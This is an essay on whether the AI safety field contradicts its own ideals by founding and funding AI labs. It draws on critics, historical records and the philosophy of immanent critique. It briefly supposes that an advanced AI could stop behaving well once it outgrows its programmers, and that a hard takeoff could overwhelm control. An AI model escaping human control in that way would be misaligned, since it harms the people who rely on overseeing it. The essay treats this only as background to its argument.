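# Can a divided field be charged with contradicting its own ideals? The case of AI safety

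## What is the charge of contradiction, and what is the objection to it?

AI safety is a field of research, advocacy and grant-making whose members say they work to prevent severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence, including human extinction. Some do technical work on alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue the goals people want it to pursue. Others work on policy or run the foundations that fund the field. The field's boundaries are disputed, but many of its members came from two overlapping movements, effective altruism and rationalism. Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. Rationalism is an online community that grew up around the website LessWrong and its founder, the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky.

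The labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are the companies that build the most capable AI models. They compete to build stronger systems and also employ many safety researchers. Critics call this a contradiction, because people who feared dangerous AI helped found and fund the companies now racing to build it.

### The charge

Scott Alexander, who is sympathetic to the field, made one of the clearest statements of the charge in *Why Not Slow AI Progress?*, a 2022 essay on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. He asked readers to imagine that oil companies and environmental activists belonged to one "fossil fuel community". Exxon and Shell would do fossil fuel capabilities, Greenpeace and the Sierra Club would do fossil fuel safety, everyone would go to the same parties, and Greta Thunberg might one day get bored of protesting and become a coal baron. He wrote that AI works like this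 now. The line between capabilities research (making AI systems bigger and better) and safety research (keeping them from becoming dangerous) is blurry, and at the time two of the biggest safety teams were at DeepMind and OpenAI, the two biggest capabilities companies.

Alexander says many people in AI safety believe that an unaligned AI could end the world, that nobody yet knows how to align one, and that the best chance is to delay the most powerful systems until somebody does. For anyone who holds those beliefs, helping to advance AI looks like the opposite of what they think should be done. Being close to an industry is not in itself a contradiction, since aviation needs people who build aeroplanes as well as people who stop them crashing, and Alexander grants that people at the labs probably see their own work that way.

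Alexander then adds history that gives the charge much of its force. In his telling, safety proponents started the best capabilities companies, and did so for safety reasons. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, was a very early advocate of AI safety, and Alexander guesses that DeepMind hoped to gather the talent under careful people who could check their work without competitive pressure. The press presented OpenAI, which Elon Musk and Sam Altman founded with others, as a company that would stop AI from destroying the world. Alexander admits that he doesn't fully understand the founders' reasoning, since creating a competitor to DeepMind probably started a race. Anthropic began when some of OpenAI's safety researchers left to create what they billed as an even more safety-conscious alternative, and he writes that most of the $580 million in its big funding round came from rationalists and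 effective altruists whom that pitch had convinced. The complaint is therefore that safety people not only failed to fight these companies but kept creating them and leading the investment in them. If Alexander is right about the motives, the field also cannot blame outsiders for capturing a good cause, because the founders were acting on that cause.

Alexander makes the arrangement look absurd but, with some discomfort, defends it. He writes of "our arguments", which suggests that he sympathizes with the people he describes, and he concludes that the field should not turn on the labs. He argues that a campaign of shame would do most harm to the companies most responsive to it, and would give the lead to firms that care less about safety, or to China. (He imagines superintelligence coming from OpenAI in 2040, from Facebook in 2044 or from China in 2048. He says that he made up the first two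 dates, and the third looks no firmer.) Safety researchers, he adds, would also risk losing their funding, their access to the latest models and the goodwill of other AI researchers.

Émile P. Torres, a philosopher and historian who writes about human extinction, brings the same charge from outside and without the sympathy. In Salon's *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse* (2024), Torres argued that no group has done more than the "doomers" to accelerate the race to AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches human abilities across the board). Much of the evidence concerns named people:

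- Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a major donor to both movements, calls AGI by far the biggest risk of the century. He also invested early in DeepMind and led a funding round that helped Anthropic to get started.
- Musk signed a 2023 open letter that asked labs to pause the training of their most powerful systems for at least six months. Four months later he announced an AI company of his own.
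- Yudkowsky wants governments to shut down the large computer farms where companies train such systems. Torres does not accuse him of founding a lab, but holds him responsible all the same, because his writings and conferences drew future founders to the subject and helped DeepMind's founders to find money.

Torres asks why these people take part if they are so worried. Torres compares them to someone who drills a hole in a boat and then demands to be captain, and concludes that governments should stop listening to them and to the rationalist and effective altruist movements they belong to.

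Other critics have made the charge more briefly. In *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’* (2022), the computer scientist Timnit Gebru blamed effective altruism's influence on AI research for a race to proliferate harmful systems. In *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI* (2026), the blogger henryaj, a long-standing effective altruist, wrote that many people in the movement who worried about AI had ended up in key roles at companies accelerating the technology they feared. He concedes that nobody knows what would have happened without them; perhaps other people would have built the same systems.

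### External, internal and immanent critique

Critics who call this a contradiction, rather than simply a mistake or a wrong, judge the people they accuse by those people's own standards. Philosophers of social criticism classify critiques by the source of their standards.

External critique judges people by a standard that the critic justifies independently, whether or not those people accept it. For example, a critic who thinks that racing to build AGI endangers everyone can condemn any lab that races, including one whose founders never thought about safety.

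Internal critique measures people's conduct against the norms they openly accept. Stahl (2013), in *What is Immanent Critique?*, gives the example of people who shape a nation's foreign policy and see themselves as supremely concerned with human rights, while the nation acts without regard for them. The critic does not need a theory of human rights, because the policymakers have already supplied the standard. But as Stahl points out, the mismatch does not settle whether people should change their actions or their beliefs. A lab founder who accepted such a criticism could close the lab or stop saying that labs are dangerous.

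Immanent critique also takes its standard from the practice it criticises, but it may show that the practice's accepted norms must change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Critical Theory (Frankfurt School)* (2023) explains that this standard is often implicit in what people do and how they understand themselves. The participants may therefore not yet recognise it as theirs.

In *The Limits of Immanent Critique*, the philosopher Rachel Fraser (2023) explains the difference between internal and immanent critique using two critics of a society that believes in meritocracy. The internal critic complains that birth still counts for more than talent, and assumes that the society could live up to its ideal better if it tried. The immanent critic denies this. She argues that successful people will pass their advantages on to their children until inheritance outweighs talent, so a society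 that lives by the ideal will end up violating it and needs a different one. Fraser offers this argument as an illustration and does not commit herself to it.

### Three meanings of "contradiction"

The word itself covers at least three different faults, and critics of AI safety slide between them.

A person's beliefs are inconsistent if they cannot all be true together. Someone who thinks the chemist always closes at five, but plans to collect a prescription there at six, has inconsistent beliefs. Anthropic responds to this kind of charge in *Claude's Constitution*, the document that describes how it wants its AI model Claude to behave. The company acknowledges that it is developing a technology it considers potentially among the most dangerous in history. It denies that this is a contradiction and calls it "a calculated bet" that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have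 developers focused on safety at the frontier than developers who care less. These beliefs are consistent. "This technology is very dangerous" and "we should build it" clash only if nobody else is going to build it anyway, or if one more builder makes matters worse. A critic can reject the assumption about what other developers will do, but then the complaint is that Anthropic believes something false, not that its beliefs are inconsistent.

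Conduct can also fall short of professed ideals. Suppose a father tells his children never to text while driving, but does it himself. His beliefs may be consistent, since he knows that it is dangerous, but he doesn't follow his own advice. Torres's question about why worried people take part is mostly a charge of this kind. To support the charge, a critic has to say exactly what the ideal was, because "Nobody should build this until we know how to make it safe" forbids founding a lab, while "Careful people should get there first" may require it.

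Finally, a norm can defeat itself. An insomniac resolves to try as hard as she can to fall asleep, and the trying keeps her awake. She is sincere, she acts on her resolution, and her beliefs need not conflict. Fraser calls a norm structurally self-undermining when adopting it gives rise to violations of that same norm. Some of the remarks already quoted suggest this kind of failure, which does not require hypocrisy. Torres writes that people inadvertently set off a race when they meant to build a safe AGI first. The example in henryaj is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method that turns a raw language model into a helpful assistant by rewarding the answers that people prefer. Two early effective altruists, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, helped to invent it as an alignment technique, and on his account it proved essential to building the systems they were worried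 about.

Internal critique suits the case of the father who texts, and immanent critique suits the case of the insomniac's resolution. A reply that answers one charge may not answer the other.

### The heterogeneity objection

Alexander's fossil fuel comparison counts against AI safety only if the people who want delay and the people who founded the labs are in some sense the same group. Alexander does use one pronoun for both when he writes that "they keep creating" the companies. But nobody thinks that Greenpeace contradicts itself because Exxon drills for oil. The two organisations have opposite views, and putting both under the heading "fossil fuel community" would not make their disagreement an inconsistency. Torres generalises further, from Tallinn, who both warned of the danger and funded the labs, to whole movements, whose members include people who did only one of these things or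 neither.

Internet users have a name for the mistake that may be lurking here. As English in Progress' *goomba fallacy explained* describes it, a reader sees two contradictory opinions in one online community and decides that everyone there is stupid, without noticing that different people hold the two opinions. (The name comes from a meme featuring Goombas, the little brown mushrooms of the Super Mario games.) The heterogeneity objection is the grown-up version of this retort. No well-known defender of AI safety seems to have written it out in full, but a reconstruction would go something like this:

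1. Some people in AI safety professed the ideal that nobody should build dangerous AI before anyone knows how to make it safe. Other people, who did not share that ideal, built the labs.
2. Nobody contradicts himself by disagreeing with someone else, and a set of people does not contradict itself merely because its members disagree. Only a body that forms judgements and acts on them as one could do that, and AI safety is not such a body.
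3. A critique that takes its standard from its target needs a single target that both holds the standard and violates it.
4. Therefore no such critique can convict AI safety of contradiction. What critics have found is a disagreement.

The claim that some people professed the ideal while others built the labs is historical, and letters, founding documents and investment records can support or refute it. For the claim to hold, the field must have had two factions with different members, and the builders must never have accepted the ideal that critics say they betrayed. A faction here is a set of people within the field who share a view on a disputed question, mainly whether safety-minded people should build labs. Someone who preached against a race and then funded one would be an exception, but the charge would then apply to that person and not to the field. Torres presents Tallinn as such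 a person. If both factions shared an ideal that founding a lab violated, the builders would be open to the charge as a faction.

The claim about disagreement sounds obvious for a crowd but much less so for a company. If a company's published policy promises one thing and its sales department does another, customers will not accept the excuse that different employees were responsible, because the company itself made the promise and broke it. Philosophers use the term "group agent" for a group organised to form judgements and act on them as one body. Fraser argues that requirements of coherence have authority only over agents, and the objection depends on this claim. It is a separate question whether AI safety, or any organisation within it, is more like the company than the crowd.

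One claim about method is that a critique needs a single target that both holds the standard and breaks it. This seems hard to deny for internal critique, because if nobody accepts the norm, there is nothing to measure the conduct against. It is less clearly true of immanent critique. Stahl holds that the proper objects of social criticism are practices, institutions and customs rather than the actions of individuals, and he reads Marx as describing practices that are divided from within by the opposing interests and norms of different groups. If a critic can find a contradiction in such a practice, or in a norm that defeats itself, she may not need to find a single person or body that both holds the standard and breaks it.

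## Did people in AI safety disagree about building labs from the start?

The heterogeneity objection starts from the historical claim that the people in AI safety who thought nobody should build dangerous AI yet were not the people who built the labs. That division is easy to find today. Eliezer Yudkowsky, for example, wants governments to shut down the data centers that companies such as Anthropic depend on. But someone who opposes a lab now may have welcomed it when it opened, and people tend to remember their old opinions as closer to their current ones than they were. So for each lab, what people wrote or did at the time is better evidence than what they recalled years later.

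### DeepMind, 2010

DeepMind's founders and its later critics came out of the same small circle. Justen's *A guide to the AI tribes* traces that circle to the Extropians, a techno-optimist mailing list of the 1990s. Its members included the philosopher Nick Bostrom, Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, and the teenage Yudkowsky, who soon became a prominent voice there. Around 1998, Yudkowsky wanted to reach as fast as possible the Singularity, roughly the moment when machine intelligence surpasses ours. He then grew more worried, and in 2001 he set out a technical agenda for designing a benevolent AI, though he never found a design that satisfied him.

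By 2010, he had been thinking about the danger for most of a decade. At a party after that year's Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI, he introduced Legg and his co-founder Demis Hassabis to the investor Peter Thiel. Within weeks, Thiel made the first major investment in DeepMind.

Justen is retelling this some fifteen years later, and an introduction at a party is not an endorsement. Yudkowsky may have had unspoken reservations. Still, he probably wouldn't have helped the founders find money if he had thought that nobody should start the company.

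Part of the explanation may be that Yudkowsky's own organisation, the Singularity Institute, had not yet given up on building AI. The institute was a research nonprofit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). *Big Picture AI Safety* (McLean, 2024), a set of interviews with people in the field, includes an account from Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development. She said that when the institute turned to safety, it kept the goal of building AGI and only started to put more weight on making it safe. This is a critic's account from 2023 or 2024, so it needs some caution. But if she is right, the people who now want to stop the labs were not yet opposed to the people who founded the first one, because both groups meant to see AGI built carefully.

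The other large camp in today's disputes was barely involved yet. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the richest foundation in the effective altruist movement, was initially sceptical of AI safety. Its co-founder Holden Karnofsky wrote a harsh critique of the Singularity Institute in 2012, and according to Justen, the foundation made AI risk an official focus only in 2016.

There is little evidence that AI safety was divided over the founding of DeepMind. Anyone who defends that claim needs to name somebody who objected in 2010, and the most obvious candidate was helping DeepMind at the time.

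### OpenAI's first week

OpenAI announced its launch on 11 December 2015, and MIRI congratulated it the same day. In MIRI's *OpenAI and other news* (2015), the institute's director, Nate Soares, called the launch the biggest news of the month. He had been talking with Sam Altman and Greg Brockman while they put the team together, and he looked forward to working with them. He wrote that he expected OpenAI to do alignment research "in addition to AI capabilities research".

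In November 2021, Soares struck out that sentence and added a note. As far as he remembered, he had felt some cautious optimism and "a bunch of pessimism", and had written only from the optimism. He also said he never meant to suggest he was hoping for more capabilities research. His account may well be accurate, and he deserves credit for correcting the post in public. But he was recalling his feelings six years later, when people at MIRI thought much worse of OpenAI. Readers in 2015 learned from the post that MIRI was pleased, whatever Soares felt at the time.

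Other early notices were neutral. Conn's *OpenAI Announced* (2015) simply reprinted the press release on launch day on the website of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology. MIRI's next newsletter, which the institute also carried as *Why MIRI matters and other MIRI news*, listed the new $1 billion nonprofit among its news items.

Scott Alexander published the first long objection, *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), on his blog Slate Star Codex six days after OpenAI's launch. The Future of Life Institute ran it as a guest post with the same date. Alexander objected to OpenAI's plan to give its work away. Elon Musk and Altman had told the journalist Steven Levy that they wanted many AIs in the world rather than just one. Altman expected OpenAI's systems to surpass human intelligence eventually, and said they would still be open source and usable by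 everyone.

Alexander thought this could be fatal. He imagined a race between Dr. Good, who will test his AI until he is sure of it, and Dr. Amoral, who only wants to finish first. Skipping the tests is quicker, so Dr. Amoral wins any fair race. The hope had always been that the best researchers would understand the stakes and join Dr. Good, making the race unfair in his favor. But if Dr. Good publishes his work as he goes, Dr. Amoral can download it and run the AI before Dr. Good has finished testing.

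Alexander granted that openness makes sense if AI improves slowly and stays easy to control, because the main worry then is who owns it. He doubted that AI would develop this way. He feared a "hard takeoff", a jump from something like a cow's intelligence to something far beyond ours in perhaps a month. One of his reasons was that evolution took millions of years to produce early humans, then produced modern ones very quickly with what look like small further changes. After such a jump, nobody would have time to share the AIs. He also expected control to be hard, since a program that behaves well when it is as intelligent as a cow may not do so once it is smarter than its programmers. He didn't think a company growing too rich from a well-behaved AI was so terrible compared with these dangers.

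The essay is weaker evidence of a split than its tone suggests. Alexander was objecting to open-sourcing AI, not to founding a lab. His argument even requires a lab, because somebody has to be Dr. Good, learn how to build advanced AI and then hold off. At the end, he also wondered whether OpenAI was a desperate gamble by Dr. Good to keep up with careless teams, which he had heard were moving faster than anyone expected. If so, he wrote, he would not question the decisions of people smarter and better informed than he was.

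### The argument about openness

People in and around the field argued about openness through the following year. In March, Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist who had helped start a petition for transparency in AI, answered Alexander in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2016). He supported open-source AI and said he wanted public opinion to turn against secret, large-scale AI projects. That comes closer to an objection to labs, but it applies to secretive ones, and OpenAI was then promising to be open.

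Bostrom was more cautious. His book *Superintelligence* had already persuaded many people, apparently including some of OpenAI's backers, to take the danger seriously. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2016), he judged that sharing AI research would do mostly good in the short run, since more people could use it at little extra cost. Over the longer run, he worried that sharing would shrink the leading developer's head start. To illustrate with numbers that are not Bostrom's, a developer with a year's lead can spend several months on safety and still finish first. If everyone publishes everything and the lead shrinks to two weeks, the developer can't spend longer than that on safety without falling behind. He made exceptions for openness about safety techniques and about a developer's goals, which he thought plausibly good for both people alive now and future generations.

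Bostrom mentioned OpenAI as an organisation that had made openness part of its brand. He said he aimed to introduce considerations, and he did not claim to settle the matter. He also thanked Paul Christiano and all three of DeepMind's founders, Hassabis, Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, for their help. In 2016 the people running labs and the people writing about the dangers of labs were still commenting on one another's drafts.

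The AI researcher Viktoriya Krakovna made the plainest statement of disagreement from these years in *Clopen AI* (August 2016). She wrote that people both inside and outside the AI safety community disagreed about openness. Many feared that one company would end up with the power to create AGI and choose its values, while many others feared that somebody would misuse AGI code once it was public. She proposed a compromise in which developers would share papers and data fairly freely but hold back most of the code. For example, they might publish the part of a program that sets its objective, so that the public could check it, but not the part that pursues the objective.

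OpenAI's founders could see the force of Alexander's argument. The blogger Simon Willison (2024) quoted an email in which the OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever accepted that if a hard takeoff occurs, and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, then open-sourcing everything makes it easy for someone unscrupulous to build the unsafe kind. Sutskever thought OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, but that sharing was the right strategy in the meantime, partly because it helped with recruitment.

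So people in the field did disagree publicly in 2015 and 2016, but mostly about whether a lab should publish its work rather than whether labs should exist. Sutskever and Alexander even agreed about what would happen if AI took off quickly and the code was public. Quoting "Should AI Be Open?" therefore doesn't show that AI safety opposed OpenAI.

### Opposition to OpenAI itself

By 2017 at least one person in the community was openly saying that OpenAI should not exist in its current form. The blogger Ben Hoffman wrote a post called *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* and argued that this was true whether or not OpenAI was on the path to superintelligence.

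Suppose it was. Hoffman wrote that DeepMind was well ahead of everyone else before OpenAI, and that a developer with a comfortable lead can stop and check its work when it thinks it is close to something dangerous. Once there is a credible rival, the lead is no longer comfortable. Each team may then cut corners because it trusts itself more than the other, and each can see the other doing so. By publishing its results, OpenAI would also help create more competitors, some of whom might care less about safety than DeepMind did.

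Hoffman thought it more likely that OpenAI's research had little to do with superintelligence. In that case, he argued, the harm would come from distraction. Newcomers who heard about AI safety would find an organisation that mainly improved present-day AI, and money and talent would move away from places such as MIRI that worked on the long-run problem. He noted that Open Philanthropy's largest grant ever had just gone to OpenAI.

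Hoffman was careful not to accuse anyone of bad faith. He described the founders as people who were trying to do good, and he praised the safety work of his former housemate Christiano, who had by then taken a job at OpenAI. (I count the job as approval of a sort, since it is hard to find anything that Christiano wrote about the founding itself.)

Even Hoffman's case against OpenAI rests on the advantages of leaving DeepMind alone in the lead, so it isn't an objection to labs in general. Yudkowsky was harsher. By 2021 he had written that OpenAI's launch trashed humanity's chances of survival, but this doesn't show that he objected in 2015, when the institute he had founded sent OpenAI its good wishes.

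### Anthropic, 2021

Anthropic grew out of a disagreement about how to run a lab. The seven senior OpenAI employees who founded it reportedly did not trust OpenAI's leadership to take safety seriously enough. They responded by starting another lab, so their disagreement isn't evidence that anyone in the field opposed building labs.

Better evidence comes from 2022, when Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten that "clued-in people" disagreed about whether Anthropic had already turned to building the Torment Nexus (internet shorthand for a horrible invention that somebody builds after reading a novel that warned against it). He thought it probably would eventually. He also reported that the most common question he got on his AI safety posts was why the movement didn't fight the companies harder, and he cited two essays that discussed doing so. One essay's title called slowing AI down an "underexplored"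 strategy, which suggests that its author didn't expect many readers to be pursuing it already. Alexander agreed that most people weren't.

In 2022, MIRI's leaders were still treating Anthropic as an organisation to reason with. That year their colleague Rob Bensinger wrote a post on the Effective Altruism Forum relaying Yudkowsky and Soares's response to OpenAI's newly published alignment plan. They disagreed with the plan but strongly supported the decision to publish it, and they challenged Anthropic and DeepMind to produce plans of their own. The challenge didn't imply approval of either company, but it also fell well short of telling them to close.

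The positions have hardened since. Writing around the end of 2025, Justen calls Anthropic a flashpoint. To some people, especially around Yudkowsky, it is one more company advancing a technology that could wreck the world, and a hypocrite as well because of all its talk of safety. To others, especially around Open Philanthropy, it is the cautious developer that may save the day. They argue that only a company at the frontier can do some of the research that advanced AI will need, that its voluntary commitments put pressure on competitors to match them, and that it can warn governments if something starts to go wrong. (Justen works at a journalism centre that Coefficient Giving funds, as he discloses.)

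The evidence that people in AI safety disagreed about building labs from the start is strongest for Anthropic. Within about a year of its founding, some people in the field had put money into the company while others doubted that it should be doing what it did, and they were no longer arguing only about publishing code. But Justen reports the charge of hypocrisy as a present opinion, and nothing in his account dates it to 2021.

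### What insiders said in 2023 and 2024

Outsiders often missed these divisions. Schneier on Security's *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* sorts the public debate into doomsayers, reformers and warriors, and places all of AI safety among the doomsayers. The essay mentions that many researchers in this group were developing AI "full steam ahead", but treats this as a sign that a pause is unrealistic, not that the group might contain more than one view.

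McLean, who works for the research organisation FAR.AI, found the field more split than he had expected. Between March 2023 and February 2024, he interviewed 17 people and asked them, among other things, whether the AI safety community had made any big mistakes. Five thought the existence of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind was probably bad. Three complained that the field was too cosy with these companies. Many safety researchers work for them, may want their employer to reach AGI first, and have signed contracts that limit what they can say, in some cases for life. But Jamie Bernardi thought OpenAI might have done good overall, because ChatGPT gave the world some experience of AI and alerted policymakers. Three respondents thought campaigning for a pause was a mistake, and one favoured a pause.

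The first of these numbers means that at least five people were against the labs, but the other twelve were not necessarily in favour. McLean did not raise every topic with every person, and he warns that a count shows only how many people held a view and thought it important enough to bring up. The result also can't represent the whole field, because McLean chose people for their variety of opinion and background, their seniority and their availability. He approached some people at MIRI but none were available, so the harshest critics of the labs are probably missing.

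McLean's interviews are good evidence that a fair number of insiders regretted the labs by 2023, but very weak evidence of what those same people thought in 2015. He asked them about mistakes, which invites regrets, and he asked after ChatGPT came out, when it was obvious that the companies were racing.

Daniel Filan's answer bears on the heterogeneity objection in a different way, because he said "we" and did not object that other people had founded the labs. McLean's wording may have encouraged this, since he had asked about the mistakes of the community as a whole. Filan wondered whether it was good that the community had "collectively birthed" the three main AI organisations. He said that if people very concerned about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, you might think something was going wrong. He wasn't sure how far the community had produced the companies and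 contributed to the race between them, though it felt to him "a little bit true".

### Where the main groups stand

The groups below overlap, and people move between them. Karnofsky, for instance, left Open Philanthropy and joined Anthropic in January 2025. The positions also date from different times, some as early as 2023.

| Group | View of safety-minded people building labs | Source and date |
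|---|---|---|
| Lab staff | Anthropic defends building as a bet that careful developers at the frontier are better than careless ones. Some of its safety staff have written openly about their doubts. | Anthropic's constitution for Claude; Justen, around the end of 2025 |
| Technical researchers outside the labs | No common line. Adam Gleave wanted more voices independent of the companies. Filan saw a case for working inside them and a case for protesting from outside. | McLean, interviews of 2023–24 |
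| Policy groups and funders | Many people around Coefficient Giving see Anthropic as the cautious developer. The Future of Life Institute asked labs for a six-month pause in 2023, and in 2026 wanted red lines in law. | Justen; a statement of February 2026 on the institute's website |
| Campaigners for a pause or a ban | Opposed. Yudkowsky said in 2023 that a six-month pause was not enough and that "we need to shut it all down". | Justen |

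The policy groups' position on building labs is the hardest to determine. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute said in a February 2026 statement that people's safety and basic rights must not be at the mercy of a company's internal policy. Someone who holds that view could either welcome Anthropic's existence or want it to shut down.

### Silence and opposition

In a 2017 post, Hoffman wrote that he had talked about OpenAI with many people in the AI risk community. He said they often tried to construct the best case for it, but he had not found anyone willing to say, as their own opinion, that OpenAI as conceived was a good idea.

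Hoffman was an opponent reporting on his own conversations, and people who had gone to work at OpenAI presumably saw some merit in it. But other remarks fit his account. One commenter thanked him for writing what they assumed many people had been thinking privately, and suggested that Musk's high status made people uncomfortable pointing out his mistake. In *How to think about and deal with OpenAI*, a LessWrong discussion from October 2021, a participant asked whether there were reasons to avoid debating OpenAI's impact in public that would not apply to Microsoft or the European Union. One tentative suggestion was that such a debate might be more likely to insult "individual people who matter". Soares, if he remembers correctly, was also pessimistic in private but published only his optimistic views.

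Disagreement about OpenAI probably existed early on, but much of it stayed private. In public, people more often went along with OpenAI than opposed it. Complete silence is harder to classify, because a person who wrote nothing about OpenAI in 2015 may have approved of it, or may have disliked it and seen no use in protesting.

The heterogeneity objection depends on there being two separate sets of people, and this does not establish that. Someone who doubted in private and offered congratulations in public does not fit neatly into either set. By contrast, Greenpeace, which disagrees with Exxon about oil, does not tell new oil companies that it looks forward to collaborating with them.

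## What does immanent critique take as its object?

If the record did show two separate groups in AI safety, one that wanted nobody to build labs and one that built them, that would rule out an immanent critique of the field only if such a critique needs a single target that both holds a standard and breaks it. Philosophers disagree about whether it does. Some look for a community with shared ideals, so deep disagreement would leave them with nothing to criticise. Others expect the people they study to be in conflict, and treat that conflict as part of what they have to explain.

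### Practices and individuals

Stahl claims that social critique is about practices, not individual acts. His example is a friend, John, who is late. Telling John off is not social critique if he is late because of his own choices or character. It becomes social critique if he comes from a place where nobody arrives at the promised time, because the complaint is then about the custom rather than John himself.

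A practice in this sense is something people do repeatedly, following rules about what counts as doing it properly, though they may know these rules only by habit. They can disagree a good deal and still share a practice, as two surgeons do when they argue about whether to operate.

Torres's complaint about Jaan Tallinn, who called AGI the biggest risk of the century and invested early in DeepMind, is so far a complaint about one person. It would become social critique if people in AI safety had a custom of responding to a dangerous technology by funding a more careful version of it. There is some reason to suspect that they do, since DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all had founders or backers who cited safety as a reason for their involvement. Not everyone in the field would need to follow the custom, but the critic would have to show that it belonged to the field and not just to a few rich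 people on its edges.

### Walzer's community of shared ideals

In his Harvard lectures *Interpretation and Social Criticism* (1985), the American political theorist Michael Walzer argues that critics should stay close to the people they criticise. As Stahl reads him, social criticism continues the everyday complaints of people who share an understanding of morality. The critic takes ideals that a community already accepts and shows that they demand more than its members had noticed. She can usually find grounds for criticism, because ideals also help to justify whoever holds power and so make the community look better than it is. For example, a king who claims to rule for the good of his subjects gives them a standard by which to criticise him.

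In AI safety, the obvious shared ideal is preventing severe harm from advanced AI. People who share an ideal often argue about what it requires, so even if the field disagrees about labs, a critic of Walzer's kind could still claim that founding another competing lab violates the ideal. She would have no basis for this criticism only if the people building labs had never accepted the ideal.

Stahl thinks Walzer assumes too much agreement. Walzer's critic needs a single normative foundation that everyone accepts, and few modern practices have one. People also disagree about what their accepted ideals are, and Stahl complains that Walzer in effect sides with the dominant interpretation. In AI safety, siding with that interpretation could settle the result in advance. If lab staff and large funders have the most influence, the dominant view may be that careful people should be at the frontier,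 and a critic who starts from that view won't find much wrong with Anthropic.

In the philosopher Charles Taylor's more refined version, the critic may reject the dominant interpretation for a better one. Stahl lists several of Taylor's tests for a better interpretation: it might express the community's norms more richly, deal better with objections, or do more to keep the practice working. These tests can conflict. An interpretation that forbids new labs might deal best with the objection about racing, while one that permits them might do more to keep the field going, since, as Scott Alexander pointed out, safety researchers depend on the labs for funding and access to models. Stahl replies that a community needs a reason to prefer one test to another, and that any such reason seems to assume a standard the community already accepts.

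In his review of Stahl's *Immanent Critique*, Alexei Procyshyn finds this treatment uncharitable. He says that Walzer, Taylor and Alasdair MacIntyre describe their own work as internal or constructive criticism, so Stahl is faulting them for failing at something they never attempted. Stahl can partly answer this, because Walzer claims that interpretation can transform a community's norms as well as apply them. But if Procyshyn is right, the need for a shared foundation is a point about internal critique, where hardly anyone doubts that the target must accept the norm.

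Walzer's approach also needs ideals that people still hold. According to Stahl in *Habermas and the Project of Immanent Critique*, the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas holds that modern capitalist societies no longer have suitable ideals. AI safety looks like a much better case, because its members constantly publish their ideals and use them to recruit.

### Norms that people hold each other to

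Stahl's own account requires less agreement. He starts by asking what it means for a community to have a norm. It can't just mean that people behave in a regular way, because any stretch of past behaviour fits many different rules, and people sometimes break the rules they have. It also can't mean that they have the whole rule in mind, because nobody can picture in advance every case a rule covers.

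His answer draws on the American philosopher Robert Brandom. A community has a norm when each member recognises every other member as entitled to criticise her for breaking it. Members must also be ready to judge one another's criticisms. Suppose a man pushes into a queue at a bus stop, a woman complains, and he says he didn't see her. By making an excuse, he accepts that she was entitled to complain. If she had complained about the colour of his coat, the others would have thought her odd. The queue can also have a rule about saving a place for a friend even if nobody in it could state that rule.

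On this account, conflicting norms can coexist in one practice, so disagreement alone does not defeat the critique. The critique would fail if the factions were not accountable to each other at all. Replying to criticism does not by itself show accountability, since an oil company may reply to Greenpeace to protect its reputation without thinking that Greenpeace has any right to a reply.

There is some evidence that the factions in AI safety do answer to each other. In an email not meant for the public, Ilya Sutskever conceded part of Alexander's argument about open-source AI. In 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares challenged Anthropic and DeepMind to produce alignment plans, as if the companies had to explain themselves to the field. When Anthropic discusses the charge of contradiction, it gives reasons rather than dismissing the question. These cases suggest a norm that a lab must be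 able to justify its actions on grounds of safety.

That is much weaker than a norm against founding labs, and the early evidence for such a norm is poor. MIRI congratulated OpenAI on the day it launched, and many people who had doubts apparently kept them private.

A critic who uses Stahl's method may therefore find a norm she doesn't want. Stahl imagines a community whose members believe in equality between men and women but don't object, and sometimes approve, when men treat women badly. It has an explicit norm of equality and an immanent norm of discrimination. The critic might find that people in AI safety professed extreme caution but admired, funded and went to work for those who built AI carefully. "Build it carefully" would then be the immanent norm. Stahl accepts that an immanent norm can be bad. It gives people some reason to bring their beliefs into line with it, but he calls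 that reason very weak in the discrimination case, because there are much better moral reasons against doing so.

### Jaeggi's shared problem

Rahel Jaeggi, a German philosopher in the same tradition, looks for a shared problem where Walzer looks for shared ideals. Much of her work is about forms of life, such as the family or the city, which she defines as bundles of social practices "geared to solving problems" (quoted in Susen 2022, *Between Forms of Life and Immanent Criticism*). These problems have a history, and people's norms affect what counts as a problem. AI safety is probably too small and too young to be a form of life, since Susen lists stability, depth and a degree of self-sufficiency among the criteria. But Jaeggi applies much the same reasoning to institutions and single practices.

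Jaeggi, in *How to Derive Ought from Is*, asks why a city without public spaces is a bad city rather than something else. It still has houses, streets and a subway, but she doubts that counting features can settle the question. She answers that the city was a response to a problem that still exists. The deficient city occupies the place where a solution should be, so it is reasonable to judge it as a city.

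For AI safety, the problem might be how to get through the arrival of powerful AI without a catastrophe. Members could disagree completely about the solution and still be working on the same problem together, some by founding labs and others by campaigning for a pause. If their combined efforts made a catastrophe more likely, theirs would be a deficient safety field, because worried people would still be bringing it their money and talent. Ben Hoffman made this sort of complaint when he said that OpenAI would divert newcomers from long-run safety work.

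People other than critics also see founding a lab and asking for a pause as responses to one problem. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) cites both broad support for the 2023 moratorium and the founding of Safe Superintelligence, the lab Sutskever started after leaving OpenAI, as evidence that people in AI safety and AI ethics share an objection to unconstrained AI. This is a passing remark, and it doesn't show that Sutskever and the campaigners for a pause would accept the same description of their problem.

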